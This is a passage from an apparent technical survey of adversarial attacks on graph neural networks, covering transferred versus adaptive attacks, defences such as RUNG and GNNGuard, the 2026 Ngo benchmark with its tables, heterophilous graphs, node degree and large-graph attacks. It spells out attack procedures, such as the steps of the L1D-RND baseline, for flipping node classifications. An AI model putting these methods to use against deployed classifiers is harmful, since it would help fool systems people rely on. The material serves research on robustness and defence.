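### Would a real attacker know the defence?

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data. Ngo and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark on this view. They call a test practical when neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they exclude attacks designed to bypass a particular defence. If an operator can keep the defence secret, a transferred attack may give a better estimate of the risk.

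But the results for RUNG suggest that an attacker can do better just by knowing the type of defence, because they can train a copy. Many defences have public code, and an attacker can prepare for several. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

An attacker who can't identify the defence may still have a better surrogate than an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest attacks on all test nodes for each of their eight models and tried them on the other seven. The attack designed for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases, but attacks designed for another defence often worked well too. Attacks designed for ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up version of the graph while it trains, often transferred best. Testing a defence only with attacks transferred from a GCN can therefore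 underestimate even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence.

They published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A model that fails the test is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection did not include the attacks designed for it.

### Defences since 2023

RUNG is the clearest case of a newer defence that has faced adaptive attacks on single nodes. Some earlier defences give very different neighbours less weight but never ignore them, so each fake neighbour pulls the target a little further and the effect adds up. RUNG gives each link the weight

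max(0, 1/y − 1/γ)

where y is the distance between the two nodes' vectors, adjusted for their degrees. With γ = 3, a link has a weight of 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.17 at a distance of 2. From a distance of 3 onwards it has no weight at all, so adding more such neighbours gains the attacker nothing.

Hou and colleagues ran PGD directly on each model. These are the shares of target nodes in Cora ML that stayed correctly classified, with budgets relative to the target's degree:

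| Model | No attack | Half the degree | The degree | Twice the degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network that ignores links | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| GCN | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3% | 17.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| RGCN | 84.6% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| NoisyGNN (2024) | 82.5% | 47.8% | 36.1% | 4.1% |
| HANG (2024) | 83.1% | 60.1% | 39.5% | 5.6% |
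| RUNG | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |

Jaccard-GCN and RGCN again do little better than a GCN, and GNNGuard's advantage nearly vanishes at the largest budget. Only RUNG remains robust, but with a budget of half the target's degree it is only as accurate as the network that ignores links, and with larger budgets it is slightly less accurate. An attacker can therefore still remove the benefit of using the graph. Results on CiteSeer are similar. With a budget equal to the degree, RUNG classified 67.3% of targets correctly, compared with 69.3% for the network that ignores links.

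These tests don't show conclusively how robust RUNG is. RUNG's own developers ran them and used only PGD, although greedy brute force was the strongest single-node attack in the 2022 study. It's also unclear how many predictions should stay the same at the largest budget, since adding that many edges can change a node's correct label.

Some other recent defences have faced adaptive attacks only on the whole graph. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) uses a language model to rate each edge from 1 to 6 and removes those rated below 4. In one of its single-node tests, with five changes per target, the defence raised a GCN's accuracy from 55.1% to 84.1%, but the attack was ordinary Nettack, not adapted to the defence. In the adaptive test, the attacker changed 5% or 10% of the edges in PubMed and added only edges rated 4 or higher. The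 defence still helped, and the paper's explanation is that edges that pass the filter do less damage, as in the example graph.

*RGDM* (2026) adds artificially generated links to the graph before training. Its adaptive attacker runs Metattack on the enlarged graph with a 25% budget. The defence still outperformed the method it builds on, but according to the paper, these results do not certify robustness against arbitrary white-box attacks.

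*GPromptShield* (2026) argues that defences should stop relying on hand-picked properties such as word similarity, because an attacker can easily respect the same property. It describes an alternative that trains a detector on edges from simulated attacks and removes whatever looks unlike the original graph. An attacker who has the detector, or can train a similar one, could still limit the search to edges it accepts, so the detector needs the same kind of adaptive test as the Jaccard filter.

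## Which nodes, graphs and models are easiest to attack

On citation networks, nodes with few links are the easiest to attack. The first changed edge does even more damage on some graphs where links mostly join different classes, but Nettack fails almost completely on them. The best evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who ran seven attacks under the same rules.

### The benchmark

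Earlier papers tested their attacks on different data splits, targets and victim models, often with the models' settings fixed in advance. Ngo and colleagues used three homophilous citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages (Squirrel and Chameleon), and the much larger OGB-arXiv. They attacked nine defended models and four undefended ones: GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, which combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours.

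For each of five random data splits, they tuned every model for accuracy on the clean graph and trained the best version three times. Each time, they attacked 50 test nodes that the model classified correctly:

- the ten with the most links
- the ten with the fewest links
- the ten with the widest margins
- the ten with the narrowest margins
- ten chosen at random

Most results average over 750 attacks. The attack budgets ranged from one to five edges. The study took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them for tuning.

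Six of the attacks are Nettack, GOttack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and SGA. In the main tests, they all used surrogates and had no access to the victim. The seventh, L1D-RND, is a nearly random baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed to check how much the more complex methods gain. It needs no surrogate and no labels:

1. Choose at random whether to add or delete an edge.
2. To add one, draw a random sample of nodes that the target isn't linked to, and link the target to the one with the most links.
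3. To delete one, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours. For each, add up the feature values of that neighbour and all the nodes linked to it, and remove the neighbour with the highest total.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

### Results on citation networks

On the three citation networks, Nettack caused the highest misclassification rate in 36 of 48 evasion settings when it could change two to five edges. When attacks could change one edge, PR-BCD led most often, but in only four of 12 settings.

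PR-BCD did best when the victim was a GCN, like its surrogate. These are the shares of targets misclassified on Cora after an evasion attack with two edges:

| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 43.1% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| L1D-RND | 22.5% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 41.6% |

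Nettack loses much less effectiveness than PR-BCD when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. This may be because PR-BCD fits its changes closely to the surrogate's nonlinear layers, while Nettack's linear score depends mainly on which nodes are within reach and which class their words suggest. Other kinds of network also use this information.

Against a GCN, Nettack flips more than twice as many targets as the baseline, L1D-RND. Against PNA, its success rate is only eight percentage points higher, so a simple attack can do most of the damage. With one edge, L1D-RND is the strongest of all seven attacks on PNA on all three citation networks.

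GraphSAGE was the most robust of the four undefended models. Across the three graphs and five budgets, Nettack's evasion attacks flipped an average of 44.8% of targets on GraphSAGE and 48.5% on GIN, the next most robust. On Cora, however, GraphSAGE's advantage over a GCN disappeared as the budget grew. With a budget of one edge, Nettack flipped 22.0% of targets on GraphSAGE and 29.6% on the GCN, but with five edges it flipped 63.7% of targets on both models.

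Retraining added to the damage only on the two smaller graphs. With one edge, Nettack's average rate rose from 26.7% under evasion to 32.6% under poisoning on Cora, and from 26.1% to 34.8% on CiteSeer. On PubMed it fell slightly, from 31.0% to 30.1%. This is consistent with some of the increase being ordinary variation between training runs, because a model trained on more labels should change less from one run to the next. The models trained on 10% of the nodes, which is about 270 papers on Cora and nearly 2,000 on PubMed.

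Tuning the victim model also changed misclassification rates by about five percentage points on average, in either direction. On Cora and CiteSeer, tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings. For example, the share of GIN's targets that SGA's poisoning attacks flipped rose by about 15 percentage points after tuning. On PubMed, tuning made GraphSAGE harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues tuned only for accuracy on clean data, not for robustness. Two published attacks can easily differ by less than five points, so their results are hard to compare if the victims were tuned differently.

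### Graphs whose links join different classes

The order of the attacks changes completely on Squirrel and Chameleon. These are the shares of a GCN's targets that each attack flipped under evasion:

| Attack | Cora, 1 edge | Squirrel, 1 edge | Squirrel, 5 edges | Chameleon, 1 edge | Chameleon, 5 edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 1.87% | 2.13% | 3.07% | 6.27% |
| GOttack | 28.53% | 13.33% | 13.60% | 23.47% | 22.80% |
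| SGA | 26.27% | 52.00% | 66.80% | 45.47% | 55.33% |
| PGD | 29.33% | 47.73% | 64.80% | 44.00% | 59.47% |
| FGA | 27.87% | 62.40% | 71.60% | 62.40% | 61.07% |
| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 69.87% | 73.07% | 58.00% | 73.47% |
| L1D-RND | 13.20% | 24.93% | 71.47% | 21.87% | 66.53% |

With one edge, PR-BCD flipped 524 of 750 targets on Squirrel, while Nettack flipped 14. Nettack did no better with five edges.

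Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models, changing one edge flipped the predictions for 34.0% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the homophilous ones. With five edges, the rates were 46.9% on the heterophilous graphs and 52.2% on the homophilous ones. Both heterophilous averages understate what a well-chosen attack can do, because they include Nettack, which flipped very few targets on those graphs.

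#### Why the best edge to add can be different

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) analyses how attacks on a graph depend on whether its edges tend to join nodes of the same class (homophily) or different classes (heterophily). An effective change to the edges always makes a homophilous graph less homophilous, but it can make a heterophilous graph more or less homophilous, depending on the nodes' degrees.

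A simple model shows why. Suppose there are two classes, with a feature of +1 for nodes in the first and −1 for nodes in the second. Every node has d links, and a share h of them go to its own class. If the network takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, a node in the first class gets on average

[1 + d(2h − 1)] / (d + 1)

With h = 0.8, this is positive for every d. A positive average points to the first class, so the attacker should link the target to the second class.

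With h = 0.2 and five links per node, the average is −0.33. Nodes in the first class now look like the second class after averaging, so a network trained on this graph learns to associate a negative average with the first class. Linking the target to more nodes of the second class would make the correct prediction more confident. The attacker should instead link it to nodes of its own class, which makes the graph more homophilous.

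When h = 0.2 but each node has only one link, the average is +0.2 because the node's own feature still outweighs its neighbour's, so the best attack is the same as on a homophilous graph.

A rule such as "link the target to another class" can therefore make the target easier to classify correctly on a heterophilous graph. Nettack instead learns from the training labels which features favour which class, so its linear surrogate can also learn the heterophilous pattern.

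#### What could explain Nettack's failure

Ngo and colleagues don't give a cause, and their appendix doesn't mention any filter in the code that could have blocked the best edges. However, their results make some explanations less likely.

A linear surrogate alone doesn't explain the failure, because SGA also uses one and flipped 52% of targets on Squirrel with one edge. Nettack's degree test is an unlikely cause. In the earlier 2,000-node example, the first added edge used only about 4% of what the test allows. Squirrel has 5,201 nodes, most with far more links, so one more edge should hardly change the degree distribution. Some software also excludes deletions that would leave a node without links, but this can't matter much when nodes average about 83 links.

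GOttack considers only some of the edges that Nettack scores, so its first edge should score no higher on Nettack's surrogate than Nettack's own choice. Yet on Squirrel, GOttack flipped seven times as many targets as Nettack, and L1D-RND, which doesn't score edges at all, flipped even more. So on this graph, a high surrogate score seems to be a poor or even misleading guide to which edges change the victim model's prediction.

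One possible reason is that Nettack's scoring formula is exact only for two-layer surrogates, while Ngo and colleagues tuned GCN surrogates with two, three or four layers. They don't say how they dealt with this mismatch. Gradient attacks wouldn't have the same problem, because they can compute gradients through any number of layers.

There could also be an error in the code. Against GNNGuard on Squirrel, five of the seven attacks had exactly the same misclassification rate, 35.73%, with budgets of one, two and three edges, so that rate can't be measuring the attacks' effect. Ngo and colleagues also left Jaccard-GCN out of the heterophilous tests because of an implementation error.

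Recording Nettack's surrogate loss after each flip would narrow down the cause. If the loss were positive, the attack would be working on the surrogate but not transferring to the victim. If it stayed negative, the problem would be in the search, the list of allowed edges or the budget. Until someone runs this check, the results show only that this version of Nettack fails on these two graphs, not that exact greedy search fails on heterophilous graphs in general.

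#### Keeping a node's own features separate

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* also recommends processing a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors, which makes networks more robust. GraphSAGE does this, whereas a GCN averages the vectors together.

The benchmark results on heterophilous graphs are consistent with this advice. With one edge, PR-BCD flipped 69.9% of the GCN's targets on Squirrel and only 36.3% of GraphSAGE's. On Chameleon, the figures were 58.0% and 20.4%. Part of the difference could come from PR-BCD's surrogate, which is a GCN. But L1D-RND, which uses no surrogate, also flipped more of the GCN's targets. With two edges on Squirrel, it flipped 64.5% of them and 33.9% of GraphSAGE's.

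The advantage isn't universal. On Cora, L1D-RND did more damage to GraphSAGE than to the GCN, as the table for two edges shows.

### Nodes with many links

On the citation networks, a node's degree predicts very well how easy it is to attack. Ngo and colleagues averaged the misclassification rates of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended models:

| Links at the target | Cora | CiteSeer |
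| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The budget for these figures isn't given, so the comparison between degrees matters more than the exact rates. The rate doesn't always fall as degree increases. On Cora, for instance, it rises again to 47% for nodes with 12 links. Few nodes have that many links, and the rates for them vary widely.

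Attacks on the ten targets with the most links succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, although the models had no defences. Degree mattered even more for attacks that changed features, which succeeded on 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones.

#### How target selection hid this

Many papers chose targets as Zügner and colleagues did, some by margin and some at random. Most nodes in a citation network have few links, so this method selects few hubs. When Ngo and colleagues added the highest- and lowest-degree nodes, misclassification rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average. The average drop was 15 points on PubMed and about seven on each of the other two graphs. The largest drop, about 27 points, occurred when PGD attacked a GCN on PubMed with three edges.

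Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate how effective attacks are, which is true for someone who wants to protect well-connected nodes. But their own sample overrepresents hubs, since a fifth of the targets are the ten best-connected nodes they could find. Attacks on randomly chosen papers would succeed more often than their averages. Reporting success rates separately by degree avoids having to choose one mix of low- and high-degree targets.

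The fixed budget also makes hubs look safer than they are. The number of edges needed to flip a node grows roughly in proportion to its degree. In the simple vote count used earlier, where each new neighbour counts three times as much as an old one, a target with 50 links needs 18 added edges. An attack limited to five will fail, but Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget that grows with degree, which would allow 52. So the benchmark shows only that hubs are safe from attackers who can make just a few changes.

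#### Many links don't always protect

Squirrel is an exception to the rule about degree. Its nodes have about 83 links on average, yet changing one edge still flipped the prediction for most targets. This is probably because links protect a node only when its neighbours mostly point to the same class. One new neighbour changes very little if 80 neighbours point to the old class and three to another, but it may flip the prediction if the split is 42 to 41.

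The GCN's normalisation can also give the new neighbour more weight. For a target with 83 links, an ordinary neighbour that also has 83 gets a weight of 1/84 in one round of averaging. A new neighbour with no other links would get 1/√(85 × 2), or about 0.077, which is more than six times as much. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because L1D-RND adds links to well-connected nodes and also flipped most targets on Squirrel once it could change two edges.

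### Which nodes have labels

A node's vulnerability also depends on which other nodes the model was trained on. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) starts from the premise that a GCN is more likely to classify a node correctly if many of its neighbours are in the training set. Researchers usually choose the training nodes at random. Miller and colleagues asked whether a defender could make Nettack's task harder by choosing which nodes to label.

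They tested two ways of choosing. StratDegree labels the nodes with the most links in each class. GreedyCover tries to give every other node at least a few labelled neighbours:

1. Start with no labelled nodes, and set k to 0.
2. Pick a class at random, favouring classes that are furthest from their share of the labels.
3. In that class, find the node with the most unlabelled neighbours that have exactly k labelled neighbours themselves. Label it.
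4. If no node in the class has such a neighbour, raise k by one. Repeat until 10% of the nodes have labels.

GreedyCover spreads the labels out more than StratDegree, which may label several hubs that share the same neighbours. Both methods take little compute compared with training the network.

Miller and colleagues then poisoned the graphs, trained on them, and measured how many changes an attacker needed for a given chance of success. On the datasets from the original Nettack paper (Cora, CiteSeer and PolBlogs), the attacker often needed two to four times as many changes as when the labelled nodes were chosen at random. StratDegree's improvement is more impressive than it looks, because labelling the best-connected nodes removes them from the pool of possible targets. The remaining targets have fewer links and should be easier to attack.

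Miller and colleagues also increased the randomly chosen training set from 10% of the nodes to as much as 30%. This sometimes made the GCN more robust, but much less so than choosing the right 10%, so having more labels doesn't explain the result. Combining GreedyCover with the strongest defences often improved them too. The researchers found no consistent loss of accuracy.

The approach works only if the defender can choose which nodes to label. A company that pays people to label accounts can do this, but one that learns about fraud from customers' complaints can't. Miller and colleagues also limited the study to classifiers that assume homophily, so it doesn't show what would help on a graph like Squirrel. In simulated graphs, each of the two methods worked better than the other under some conditions.

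Two studies can therefore attack the same nodes of the same graph with the same algorithm and get different results because their training labels differ. The 2026 benchmark averages out some of this variation by using five random splits, but it doesn't test the case where a defender chooses the labels carefully.

### Large graphs

The three attacks that finished on OGB-arXiv within the 120-hour limit were SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND. The separate timings from Ngo and colleagues show why the others didn't. These are the times to change one edge for one target, without training the surrogate:

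| Attack | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack | 0.37 s | 8.0 s | 1,256 s |
| GOttack | 0.15 s | 2.9 s | 615 s |
| PR-BCD | 4.4 s | 3.4 s | 13.3 s |
| SGA | 0.33 s | 0.33 s | 0.52 s |
| FGA | 0.005 s | 0.28 s | Out of memory |
| PGD | 3.7 s | 158 s | Out of memory |

Nettack takes about 21 minutes per target on OGB-arXiv. At that rate, one-edge attacks on 150 targets (50 for each of three training runs) would take 52 hours for a single victim model, and the evaluation also included larger budgets and a second victim. Nettack is therefore too slow for large evaluations on this graph, but an attacker with only one target could easily wait 21 minutes.

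FGA and PGD ran out of memory because their code stores a number for every pair of nodes, which takes more than 100 gigabytes on OGB-arXiv. A direct attack on one node needs only the numbers for pairs that include that node, so better code could remove this limit.

SGA was the strongest of the three attacks at every budget, under both evasion and poisoning. These are its evasion results:

| Attack | GCN, 1 edge | GCN, 5 edges | GraphSAGE, 1 edge | GraphSAGE, 5 edges |
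| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

The large graph was no harder to attack than the small ones. With one edge, SGA flipped more of the GCN's targets on the large graph than on Cora, where it flipped 26.3%. PR-BCD did little better than the nearly random baseline on the GCN, and did worse than that baseline on GraphSAGE with two or more edges. PR-BCD searches random blocks of possible edges, while SGA goes straight to nodes of the most promising wrong class. This difference probably matters more when the graph has 40 classes and most nodes are irrelevant to the target.

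These figures come from one data split and a small number of targets, so chance could explain small differences between PR-BCD and L1D-RND, but not SGA's large and consistent lead.

### Models with defences

Ngo and colleagues also tested models with defences against attacks computed on ordinary surrogates. The table shows the average misclassification rate on the citation networks over all seven attacks, with evasion and poisoning combined. For comparison, the undefended models averaged 27.8% with one edge and 52.2% with five.

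| Defence | 1 edge | 5 edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RobustGCN (RGCN) | 28.8% | 55.6% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| GCORN | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| GRAND | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| RUNG | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GNNGuard | 5.5% | 17.6% |

GCORN keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal so a layer can't greatly amplify a small change. GRAND trains on randomly altered versions of the data and rewards the network for consistent predictions. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its strongest overall patterns and then prunes it. The averages for GCORN and RUNG leave out PubMed because both methods exceeded the time limit on it.

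RobustGCN gives no protection here, and Jaccard-GCN gives very little. GNNGuard does much better than the others in the benchmark, but it held up much less well than RUNG when Hou and colleagues attacked both models directly. Its low rate in the benchmark is therefore evidence that it removes the edges ordinary attacks choose, not that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

The measure can also make a defence look better than it is, because it counts only targets that the defended model classified correctly before the attack. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and all seven attacks had a success rate of zero. A network that ignores links would get the same score, however inaccurate it was. Misclassification rates therefore need to appear next to clean accuracy.

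#### When the simple attack wins

Nettack remained the strongest attack overall against defended models on the citation networks. But in one comparison across three defences, L1D-RND was strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

GRAND accounts for much of this. L1D-RND was the strongest attack on it in 13 of 15 evasion settings. On Cora, with a budget of two edges, L1D-RND flipped 63.5% of GRAND's targets, compared with 30.0% for Nettack and 41.9% for completely random changes.

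Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons for the baseline's success. First, it connects the target to nodes with many links, which can bring in information from a large part of the graph. Second, defences may be designed for the kind of edge that an optimised attack would choose, and so miss other changes.

The first reason is plausible because GRAND, in the benchmark, could combine information from up to eight links away, so one link to a hub could connect the target to much of the graph. Nettack's surrogate uses information from only two links away and, because of its normalisation, tends to favour neighbours with few links. That helps against a GCN but may be the wrong choice against GRAND.

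The baseline doesn't work against every defence. It was the weakest of the seven attacks on Jaccard-GCN in every test on the citation networks, and also the weakest on the undefended GCN. It is mainly useful as a check. If a defence withstands Nettack but fails against nearly random changes, as GRAND did, the Nettack result is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### Language models and pretrained graph models

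None of the 13 victim models in the benchmark uses a language model or was pretrained on other graphs, so the benchmark doesn't measure how vulnerable such models are. Text gives the attacker more options, since rewording a paper's abstract can change its features in ways that switching single words on or off can't. BadGraph, the 2026 attack on graphs with text, is designed to attack such models.

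Pretraining also affects whether the attacker needs a surrogate. If an operator applies a public pretrained model to a new graph without further training, anyone can download the exact weights in use. The attack is then evasion with known weights, and the attacker can test every edge on the victim model itself. If the operator trains even a small part of the model on the new graph, the attacker has to estimate that part, and a surrogate becomes useful again.
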